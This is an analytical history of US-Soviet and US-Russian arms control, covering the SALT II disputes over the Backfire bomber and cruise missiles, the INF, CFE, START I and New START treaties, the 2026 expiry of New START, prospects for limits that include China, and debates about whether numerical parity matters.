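The Backfire was a twin-engined supersonic bomber that the Soviet Union divided about equally between its long-range air force and its navy. Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* cites early estimates that put its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles. That was enough to reach the United States, at least at high altitude, but probably not to get home without refuelling. The *New York Times* wrote in 1974 of a "suicide mission". The Backfire had a probe for refuelling in the air, but the newspaper reported that the Soviets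 had no tanker fleet.

In 1973 Nitze, then on the American delegation, tried to have the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, but Kissinger told the delegation to drop the matter. After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that it would not count. Jackson wanted about 50 Backfires included in the Soviet total. Schlesinger then spent seven hours at the Pentagon questioning experts who considered it a heavy bomber, but could not change their minds. In March 1975 the American delegation put forward a draft treaty that counted the Backfire.

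But the delegation had a weak case. The CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency disagreed about the Backfire's range. The best argument that it could attack the United States and return relied on refuelling it in flight. But American bombers also depended heavily on tankers, which Washington wanted to keep out of the talks, so the delegation avoided discussing what a refuelled Backfire could do.

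Brezhnev and Carter dealt with the Backfire bomber outside the treaty. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to let the aircraft operate at intercontinental distances, by refuelling or in any other way, and would not increase its production rate. He confirmed that this meant no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

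At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have added nearly 200 Backfires by the end of 1985. If the aircraft had counted, each would have displaced a missile or another bomber. Leaving them out gave the Soviets some flexibility and let them keep a strong bomber for use against Europe and ships at sea. But the United States left its 75 FB-111 medium-range bombers and its aircraft in Europe outside the count. Both governments in effect agreed to count aircraft according to their main job, which also suited the Americans in the dispute over forward-based systems.

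Croker thought the Backfire was among the longest-running and most rancorous issues in SALT II, but not one of the major military ones. He describes it as a favourite subject of the treaty's opponents. That makes sense, because the objection was easy to explain. The treaty did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber even though it might reach Chicago, and voters could find that odd without understanding throw weight.

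### Cruise missiles

The largest American advantage came from cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a nuclear warhead and fly low to avoid radar. The Air Force wanted to put 12 to 20 of them on each B-52 so the old bombers could attack without flying through Soviet air defences.

The written version of the Vladivostok accord nearly made this impossible. In the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a former member of Ford's National Security Council staff recalls that the Americans had expected to limit air-launched ballistic missiles, which neither country possessed. The Soviet draft omitted the word "ballistic", so it also covered cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. Kissinger and Scowcroft suggested other changes but missed the omission, and the Soviets later refused to add the word. If each cruise missile had counted as one delivery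 vehicle, 100 bombers carrying 20 apiece would have used up 2,000 of the 2,400 allowed.

SALT II counted the bomber rather than the cruise missiles it carried. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles counted once toward the ceiling of 2,250 and once toward the limit of 1,320. A country with all 1,200 of the MIRVed missiles it was allowed still had 120 places left under the 1,320 limit, enough for bombers carrying 2,400 cruise missiles. A country with fewer MIRVed missiles could have more of these bombers. With its missile force of June 1979, the United States had room for 274 of them, which could carry nearly 5,500 cruise missiles.

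The Soviet Union had the same right, but it had only 156 heavy bombers, none of which carried long-range cruise missiles. The United States already had three that did. In return for this advantage, the Americans agreed that such a bomber would count like a missile with MIRVs, which it had not done at Vladivostok. They also accepted a limit of 20 cruise missiles on each bomber of an existing type. A future type could carry more, as long as the average across the force did not exceed 28.

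The protocol also banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea until the end of 1981. This mostly postponed the question, because both countries could keep testing them. Christman lists air-launched cruise missiles, the MX and Trident among the programmes that the Soviets had tried at various times to restrict severely. All of them remained possible under the treaty.

The American advantage in cruise missiles was different in kind from the Soviet advantage in SS-18s. A cruise missile takes hours to reach its target and has to get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack on silos. By Kissinger's old distinction, the SS-18s were useful for striking first and the cruise missiles for striking back. The American forces were therefore better for stability, but someone worried about the Minuteman missiles could count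 thousands of cruise missiles and still feel that the Soviet Union was ahead.

### The fight over ratification

Jackson called the treaty appeasement in a speech six days before the signing. He now had the equal ceilings he had demanded in 1972, and he and his allies attacked what those ceilings omitted. Nixon had let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, General Edward Rowny. Rowny had since retired, and in July he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty did not slow the Soviet buildup. He thought the United States would for the first time be unable to maintain essential equivalence.

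The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979) sets statements by supporters and opponents side by side. The foundation was critical of the treaty, but its summary identifies the main disagreement fairly well. The administration considered the two forces essentially equal, so it thought small differences in their parts did not matter. Opponents thought the United States was falling behind, so they believed every difference in the Soviet Union's favour made the trend worse. The two sides could therefore disagree about the treaty even if they accepted every number in the data exchange.

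Nitze objected mainly that the treaty limited the wrong things. He considered its ceilings "so high as to have nothing to do with effective arms control". He also worried that it would persuade Americans they were stronger than they were, which he thought could lead to war. His criticism of the ceilings is hard to answer, since neither country had to remove a missile with MIRVs. It is less clear that rejecting the treaty would have helped, because without it there would have been no agreed limit on MIRVs or on warheads per missile.

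The administration relied heavily on that comparison. Harold Brown told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July that American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion over the next several years with the treaty, but that without it the United States might have to spend $60 to $80 billion to keep up with a larger Soviet buildup. Leslie Gelb, a State Department official, said that spending on these forces would probably rise by 20 to 40 per cent even with an agreement, and by 50 to 60 per cent without one.

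John Lehman, one of the critics, replied that the country could keep the balance simply by restoring the programmes Carter had cut in 1977. Both estimates depended on how many weapons the Soviets would build if the treaty failed, and nobody in Washington knew that number.

Carter also warned that other countries would see the United States as a warmonger if the Senate rejected the treaty. This did little to answer Jackson, and the diplomat Foy Kohler pointed out that Soviet spokesmen kept quoting it. Christman had a better answer to the charge that the treaty was unequal. He quoted Lodal's view that the balance in the mid-1980s would depend more on what each country built than on the treaty, and he showed that the treaty left the United States free to build what it needed. If it failed to do so, Congress and the president would be at fault. But with this answer he also conceded a good deal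 to Nitze, because a treaty that left each country free to build what it needed could not have limited either very much.

The Senate never voted on SALT II. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader to delay the debate, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The treaty was already in trouble, but because of the invasion, nobody can say whether objections to its terms would have defeated it. Both governments said they would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Since it never entered into force, the Soviet Union had no legal duty to dismantle the 254 delivery vehicles it had above the limit.

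### Warheads under the ceilings

Unclassified estimates differ in how many weapons they count per missile and bomber, but all show clear growth in warheads. According to round figures commonly quoted at the time, the United States went from about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet Union from about 2,500 to 5,000. By the mid-1980s each country had somewhere around 10,000, although the number of delivery vehicles had hardly changed.

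The treaty's data show this happening over a few months. The two delegations had also agreed on figures for 1 November 1978. By the following June, the Soviet totals for ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and bombers were unchanged, but the number of launchers for missiles with MIRVs had risen by 48.

The treaty would have allowed this to go on. A Soviet force at the lower ceiling of 2,250 could have included 308 SS-18s with ten warheads, 512 SS-19s with six, and 380 submarine missiles with seven. With one warhead on each of the other 1,050 delivery vehicles, it would have had about 9,900 warheads. That is roughly four times as many as in 1972, on fewer delivery vehicles.

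The OSD Historical Office concludes that SALT made the arms race worse, because it did not limit MIRV technology and expressly permitted both countries to modernise. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, makes the milder claim that growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of limits on delivery vehicles. The milder claim is plainly true, but the stronger one holds only if the ceilings caused some of the growth, and the evidence for that is mixed.

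The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, when no agreement required it to, and put its effort into MIRVs. The Poseidon first flew in 1968, a year before the talks began. The United States would therefore probably have turned to MIRVs even without a ceiling on launchers. Soviet missiles with MIRVs were ready for testing in 1973, so their designers must have started work well before the Interim Agreement.

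The ceilings could still have affected how many of these missiles each country deployed. When a country cannot add launchers, the obvious way to expand is to put more warheads on the ones it has. Eugene Rostow, a former State Department official who opposed SALT II, argued that limits on numbers would push the Soviets to compete in quality. His argument is more plausible for submarines, which the Interim Agreement did hold back, than for ICBMs, whose buildup may already have been ending.

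The counting rules of SALT II also encouraged each side to put more warheads on its missiles. An SS-18 with one warhead counted the same toward the limit of 820 as an SS-18 with ten, so there was little reason to leave off the other nine. A rule that counted warheads would have removed this incentive, but the two governments would have needed a way to check how many warheads each missile carried.

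Politics may also have pushed up spending on American weapons. To win votes for the treaty, the administration had to show that it would not let American forces decline, and Vance promised that modernisation "must and will move forward". George Seignious, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the treaty and the Soviet weapons it allowed would together require the United States to spend more on its own weapons. The administration might have asked for that money anyway, but the debate made the request harder to refuse.

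However, the limit of 1,200 would have kept the number of Soviet missiles with MIRVs a third below the higher American estimate of 1974, though not below the lower one. The limits on warheads per missile also kept the Soviets from using all their throw weight. The treaty does not look like the main cause of the growth under either estimate.

On 26 May 1986 President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment to the SALT agreements, and that the United States would no longer base its forces on their limits. He added that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

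## Later treaties: unequal cuts to reach equal limits

In December 1987, eighteen months after abandoning the SALT limits, Reagan signed a treaty with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Like most of the treaties that followed, it set the same limit for both sides, so the side with more weapons had to make larger cuts.

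When two sides both have to cut their weapons to the same limit, the difference between their cuts equals the original difference between their arsenals, whatever the limit is. But the ratio between the cuts depends on the limit. With 1,846 missiles on one side and 846 on the other, a limit of 800 would require cuts of 1,046 and 46, a ratio of 23 to 1. At a limit of zero, the ratio is only about 2 to 1. A deep cut can therefore be easier to defend as fair than a shallow one, even though the side with more missiles gives up 1,000 more than the other in both cases.

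### Zero for both

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which were mobile missiles with three warheads each, and 957 shorter-range missiles, according to a history of the American inspectors' work that FAS has put online.

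Reagan had first proposed zero in November 1981. The Soviet Union was then deploying SS-20s within range of Western Europe, and the United States had no ground-launched missiles there that could reach Soviet territory. Moscow would have given up missiles already in service in return for the United States not deploying planned ones, the kind of exchange it had refused in 1977. In 1982 Nitze, by then Reagan's negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart privately worked out a limit of 75 launchers each in Europe, but both governments rejected it. Later that year the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the number the British and French had, if the United States deployed none. The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks.

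Gorbachev dropped the demand that British and French missiles be taken into account. With a limit of zero, the negotiators also didn't have to argue over what to measure, since two countries with no missiles of a given type are equal in launchers, warheads, throw weight and accuracy. They still had to decide which missiles the treaty would cover. It left out missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong, and Soviet ICBMs could still hit Western Europe. Soviet officers particularly resented losing 239 SS-23s, because they put that missile's range at 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover.

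### A ceiling without agreed starting figures

When an equal limit is above zero, the two sides need to know how many forces each of them has. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, failed to agree on this in more than fifteen years of talks in Vienna. The talks, on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), opened in 1973 and covered troops in central Europe. By 1978 both alliances had accepted in principle a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each. But the Pact said it had about 805,000, while NATO estimated that the Pact had about 962,000.

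| Ground troops in central Europe, late 1970s (rounded) | Starting force | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 791,000 | 91,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own figures | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's estimate | 962,000 | 262,000 |

The two sides were already nearly equal by the Pact's count and would make nearly equal cuts, but by NATO's count the Pact had to cut almost three times as many troops as NATO. If NATO's count was right and the Pact removed only 105,000 troops, the Pact would still have had about 857,000, and NATO had no reliable way to check. In 1985 NATO offered to make a small first cut without settling the figures, but the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

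In the next negotiation, on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the two sides mostly counted equipment, which is easier to inspect than soldiers. The data also improved. In November 1988 NATO published figures showing 51,500 tanks for the Pact and 16,424 for NATO. Two months later the Pact published its own figures, 59,470 for itself and 30,690 for NATO. The two sets of figures used different definitions and did not match, but the Pact had acknowledged for the first time that it had far more tanks than NATO.

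The treaty, signed in November 1990, gave each alliance the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Most of the reductions fell on the Soviet side. Inspectors could check what remained, so a mistake in the starting figures was less dangerous than it would have been in Vienna.

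But before signing, the Soviets had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. This was legal, though after Western complaints they promised in 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 of them. The treaty balanced two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a year before the treaty took effect, and most of its members later joined NATO. Governments signed a revised version with national limits in 1999, but it never came into force, and Russia left the treaty in 2023.

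### START I

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, applied the design to intercontinental weapons. The two governments exchanged figures for September 1990:

| | United States | Soviet Union | START I limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| of which heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
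| Warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| of which on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Missile throw weight (tonnes) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

The United States had slightly more warheads in total and had to give up slightly more, about 4,600 against the Soviet Union's 4,300. The difference was much larger in throw weight, where the Soviet Union had to cut 46 per cent while the United States could have increased its own by half. The limit of 3,600 tonnes, about 7.9 million pounds, was not far above the 6.5 million that Kissinger had called ideal in 1973 and doubted anyone could negotiate.

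The Soviet Union kept a larger throw weight than the United States, but the treaty halved the heavy missile force that had alarmed Jackson and Schlesinger. It also made warheads one of the main units it counted, which SALT had not done.

### Why Moscow agreed

In 1991 Gorbachev accepted a limit of 154 heavy missiles, almost exactly the number that Vance had proposed and Brezhnev had refused in 1977. Under the 1977 proposal the United States would have given up the MX, but in 1991 it kept the missile.

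Supporters of Reagan's policies credit Western pressure for the INF Treaty. By 1987 the United States had deployed missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes. Moscow could now eliminate these missiles by destroying its own, though the treaty did not limit the American aircraft in Europe that it had complained about since the first SALT talks. None of the Soviet missiles destroyed could normally have reached the continental United States. The treaty was therefore a much better deal for Moscow than one would think from comparing the 1,846 Soviet missiles destroyed with the 846 American ones.

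Pressure explains the timing less well. The Soviets first responded to the new missiles by leaving the talks, and they came back with little to offer until Gorbachev took over in 1985. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, does not explain the timing very well either. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to conclude any agreement unless Reagan confined the programme to the laboratory. He dropped that condition for INF four months later and for START in 1989, even though the research continued. If Gorbachev had feared the programme above everything else, he would have held out for limits on it.

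The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the armed forces took a large share of its output. This gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want fewer soldiers and tanks, which are expensive to keep. Economic trouble explains the INF Treaty less well, because destroying missiles the country had already paid for saved little money. Growth had also been slowing under Brezhnev, who made no such concessions.

Gorbachev and his advisers also did not believe that extra missiles made the Soviet Union safer. They spoke of "reasonable sufficiency", an idea close to the one McNamara and Nixon had used. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and take 10,000 tanks out of service in Europe, without asking for anything in return. This suggests that he was not only bargaining under pressure, since he could have kept those tanks to trade.

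The revolutions of 1989 made the later treaties easier for Gorbachev to accept, since Soviet troops were already leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia when he signed the CFE Treaty. But the Warsaw Pact had admitted its lead in tanks, and Gorbachev had announced his cuts, before any of those governments fell. The change of leader seems to best explain why Moscow moved when it did. Western missiles and the Soviet economy do more to explain what it asked for and how far it went. Brezhnev had treated large numbers as proof of his country's standing, and he might well have kept them even in a worse economy than the one he had.

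### How to count a bomber

START I compared warheads by rule, and the rules favoured bombers. A heavy bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. A bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted at about half its capacity:

- Each of the first 150 such American bombers counted as 10 warheads and could carry up to 20 cruise missiles.
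- Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as 8 warheads and could carry up to 16.

These figures differ by country, a small asymmetry in a treaty of equal limits. The differences largely offset each other, so at their maximum the figures come to 1,500 counted warheads for the United States and 1,440 for the Soviet Union.

Suppose the United States had 150 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, 100 bombers with 16 bombs each, and 4,400 warheads on missiles. It would have 6,000 warheads under the counting rules (1,500 + 100 + 4,400), but it could deliver 9,000 (3,000 + 1,600 + 4,400). The Soviet Union could have reached about 8,900 with 180 cruise missile bombers under its own counting rule, but it had only 162 heavy bombers of all kinds, while the United States already had 574.

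The Americans justified the discount for bombers with Kissinger's argument that bombers are of little use for a first strike. If so, a rule that rewards bombers over missiles makes a crisis safer. The rule also favored the country with more bombers. The negotiators did not have to decide which reason mattered more.

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, even a bomber with cruise missiles. The figure of one was a convention, since neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime and a count of the weapons on board would have been zero. The United States planned to keep 60 nuclear bombers under the treaty. With 16 weapons each, they could deliver 960, but they counted as only 60 of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed.

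Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*, give the other limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Equal limits require larger cuts from whichever country has more, which this time was the United States. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,800 warheads under the new counting rules. Russia had 521 and 1,537, so it was already under both ceilings and could have added 179 delivery vehicles. American critics complained about this, much as Gromyko had in 1977.

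### After 5 February 2026

New START could be extended only once, and the two governments did so in 2021. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep observing those limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American and Russian representatives had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but that day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

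The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that the two largest arsenals were without caps for the first time in more than 50 years. Legally, that isn't quite right. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I did not enter into force until December 1994. For most of those 17 years, the two governments observed limits that were not legally binding.

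Something similar happened in early 2026. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) declared both countries free of any obligations or "symmetrical declarations" under New START. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said American intelligence could tell whether Russia was breaking its promises, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. But inspections had stopped in 2020, and either side could change its mind without notice. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold talks.

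Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and said the response was very positive. The Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date and made no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no basis for expecting talks in the near future, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

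### Parity among three

The American government now objects to any treaty that leaves China out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in *The next era of nuclear arms control* (2026) that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, set out the complaint in Geneva the day after New START expired (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said the treaty had covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces, only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and "exactly zero" Chinese weapons. He also called the Russian lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

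Much of this speech resembles Jackson's arguments, and Russia does lead in shorter-range weapons. But DiNanno compared deployed American weapons with all of Russia's, including warheads in storage. The United States also has warheads in storage, and later in the speech he presented them as a way to expand its forces.

Russian officials still speak mainly of balance with the United States. In its statement on New START, the Foreign Ministry refers to "strategic equilibrium", wants "equal" dialogue, and blames American missile defences for upsetting the balance. Ryabkov said after Shenzhen that an agreement would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technology. This resembles the old Soviet formula of equality and equal security.

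China does not claim parity and uses its smaller arsenal as a reason to stay out of disarmament talks. In October its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that asking China to join at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). The same day its disarmament ambassador called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the country with the largest arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). China departed slightly from this position by agreeing to the Shenzhen dialogue, which commits it to discuss risks but not to make any reductions.

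How close China is to parity depends on how warheads are counted. The Pentagon says China had just over 600 warheads through 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026). Trump said China would catch up within ten years. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (NIPP, 2026) likewise describes an older Pentagon projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 as near parity. That figure is close to New START's limit of 1,550, but the limit left out stored warheads and undercounted bomber weapons. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads in total, so 1,500 would be less than a third of either total.

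If the three countries nevertheless agreed on equal limits and each had 1,550 warheads, each would face 3,100 held by the other two. A government that expects its rivals to act together will want to match their combined total. Two countries can match each other at any level, but three countries can each match the other two combined only if none of them has any weapons. If the three arsenals are a, b and c, then a = b + c and b = a + c together require c to be zero, and adding c = a + b requires all three to be zero.

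Negotiators would also face the old question of where to set an equal ceiling. With a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its force with American consent. With a limit of 600 warheads of every kind, the United States and Russia would each have to destroy at least 4,400, while China would destroy almost none. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts like these, but the United States gave up missiles in return, and China would have very little to give up.

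The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China each voluntarily limit themselves to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the former New START limit. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it fills every launcher it has. Beijing might therefore accept the limit, just as the United States could accept 2,400 at Vladivostok, but Washington might not, because China could complete its whole buildup without exceeding it.

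## Whether a lower number carries a real cost

In 1974 Kissinger advised Ford not to accept 200 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, although he thought the difference mattered only politically. Having fewer launchers can still do harm if it emboldens a rival, worries allies or turns voters against a treaty, even if the missing weapons would have been useless. Jackson's demand for equal limits rested partly on this argument. The argument is hard to test because governments seldom admit that they gave way because they had fewer missiles.

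### The argument from appearances

Nitze wrote in 1974 that the American delegation had sought "both the reality and appearance of equality". He asked what political effect recognised inferiority would have, and whether inferiority was easier to tolerate without an agreement than with one that ratified it. His second question helps explain why treaties made the issue so sensitive. A country that has fewer missiles because it stopped building them can say it had enough, but if it signs a treaty giving it the lower number, its opponents can say it has accepted second place.

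He believed Soviet leaders decided how far to push by judging the "correlation of forces", their term for the whole military, economic, political and psychological balance. If the nuclear part of that balance moved clearly in their favour, he expected them to show less restraint in local disputes, though he did not think they would want a nuclear war even if they had overwhelming superiority. He thought other countries would probably accommodate Soviet views, and some would want nuclear weapons of their own. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography, quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article in which he worried that either side might use nuclear arms "as a means of decisive pressure".

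Nitze's warning was about a large change in the balance. He thought there had been rough parity in 1969, 1972 and still in 1974, so he was not claiming that the Interim Agreement's unequal ceilings had already reduced American influence.

Schlesinger put more weight on what other people believed. He argued that, to influence their perceptions, the United States had to design its forces in ways that were appropriate "by their lights." Harold Brown shared this concern and required that American forces not look inferior. In 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan and led by Brent Scowcroft wrote that American forces existed to prevent coercion as well as to deter attack. In the excerpts republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the commission said that coercion would be possible if the public or its leaders merely believed that a Soviet attack could succeed.

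A country that buys weapons for their appearance may make itself less safe. Nitze said the cheapest and fastest way to keep up the appearance of parity was to put a new missile with perhaps four times the throw weight into the existing Minuteman silos. He admitted that this would not necessarily help stability in a crisis. A bigger missile in a vulnerable silo would be a more tempting target. He guessed that the wider set of programmes he was considering might add $2 billion to $10 billion a year to American spending.

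### Kissinger's question and Jervis's answer

At a press conference in Moscow on 3 July 1974, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He asked what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. Six weeks later he told Ford that "numbers games" over SALT missed the point. In the Gerald Ford Library's *Ford, Kissinger* (1974), he said a firm policy meant raising the defence budget by 10 to 15 per cent and being ready for crises like those over Berlin.

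Kissinger took back his question in 1979, when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in testimony on SALT II that it had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He still thought the race was futile as long as both sides kept up the balance. But if the United States dropped out of it, he expected that younger Soviet leaders would eventually work out what to do with superiority.

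His later position also concerned a large gap, so it does not show that 200 launchers would have mattered. In a speech in Brussels that September, he raised a different problem. NATO had relied on American nuclear superiority to make up for Soviet strength in Europe, so even equality was a "revolution" for the alliance, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. If he was right, equal ceilings could not solve this problem, because the United States had already lost its superiority when the Soviet Union caught up.

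The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the most thorough reply to the case for superiority, in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979–80) and *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He reasoned that once each country can destroy the other after being attacked, neither can protect itself by having more missiles. A crisis then becomes a contest over which side will run the greater risk. That depends largely on how much each side cares about the dispute, so a country with fewer missiles can prevail if it cares more.

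Jervis also thought that American officials helped create the perceptions they worried about. Few people abroad had an independent view of throw weight, so they had reason to worry if the secretary of defense called the Soviet lead dangerous, and might not worry if he called it unimportant. This is a good answer to officials who treated foreign opinion as fixed. But Carter could not have changed foreign opinion alone in 1979, because Jackson and Nitze would have kept calling the lead dangerous whatever his officials said.

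### Equality as rank

A country may also want equal numbers as a sign of its rank. Scholars of international relations use "status" to mean a country's standing in a ranking that other countries recognise. A government can't gain great-power status just by building missiles, because that status depends on other countries treating it as a great power.

William Wohlforth argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that states compete hardest for status when their ranking is unclear, as when each leads in a different kind of power. American and Soviet forces in the 1970s fit this description well, since each side led by some measures. Equal ceilings could not settle which side was stronger, but they let each government tell its public that the other had accepted it as an equal.

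In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko take psychological research on how people in low-ranked groups try to improve their standing and apply it to states. A state can adopt the practices of the leading powers in the hope of joining them, try to match them in whatever gives them their rank, or seek recognition for something else. Brezhnev's missile building fits the second strategy. In an earlier article, Larson and Shevchenko interpreted Gorbachev's foreign policy as the third, an attempt to make the Soviet Union a leader in ideas about peace and disarmament.

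This helps explain why Gorbachev could give up numbers that Brezhnev had prized. But if a wish for status can lead a government either to build missiles or to scrap them, the theory also has to predict which it will do. Larson and Shevchenko say the choice depends on whether the leading powers will admit a newcomer and whether the existing ranking seems legitimate and stable. Soviet policy soon changed more abruptly than either condition had in 1985, so Gorbachev himself is still much of the explanation.

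In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon estimated each country's status from the diplomatic recognition it received and compared it with the country's material power. Countries that received less recognition than their power would suggest started more military conflicts. The measure is rough because governments also consider trade, distance and ideology when deciding where to send ambassadors. In an experiment with political and military leaders on a Harvard course, Renshon found that people who feared losing status were more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. People who felt powerful were less affected. His work gives good reason to think that concern for status changes decisions, but it does not show that having more missiles confers status.

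Soviet leaders wanted recognition. Gromyko told the Communist Party congress in 1971 that no significant international question could now be decided without the Soviet Union or against it. A year later, Nixon signed a declaration in Moscow that included the "principle of equality", which gave them some of that recognition. Parity in missiles brought them less recognition elsewhere. After the Middle East war of October 1973, Kissinger arranged the first agreements between Israel and its neighbours largely without Moscow.

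A desire for status also cannot explain the whole Soviet position in SALT. A government that only wanted to be recognized as an equal would not have held out for higher numbers until the Vladivostok summit.

The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in February 1922 made the difference in rank explicit by allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure instead of 60. They reckoned that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be about 1.4 times the size of the Japanese one, which was below that threshold. At 60 per cent, it would be nearly 1.7 times the size, which was above it. The lower number therefore mattered militarily by their calculations, whereas the last 200 launchers did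 not by Kissinger's.

In return for Japan's lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan also avoided a building race against a much richer country when its navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought this was a good bargain. But officers who opposed him could point to the ratio for years as a national humiliation, while the treaty's advantages were harder to see. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

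### What officials believed

Steven Kull, a psychotherapist turned nuclear policy researcher, asked American defence experts why the balance mattered to them. According to a review of his book *Minds at War* in the New York Review of Books (1989), he interviewed 81 men and three women, among them former secretaries of defense, former members of the Joint Chiefs, members of Congress, and many middle-level officials and analysts. He chose people known for supporting new weapons and understanding nuclear policy, and he argued with them when their answers seemed inconsistent.

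Some respondents thought the stronger side obviously had the advantage. One congressman compared nuclear forces to big kids beating little kids. But many, perhaps most, accepted that the numbers were not militarily decisive. They wanted to match the Soviet Union because they thought allies, third-world governments, American voters or the Soviets themselves believed the numbers mattered. A former member of the Joint Chiefs said he was "not really concerned about the military aspect of nuclear balance", but he thought people in the third world "just count" missiles and submarines.

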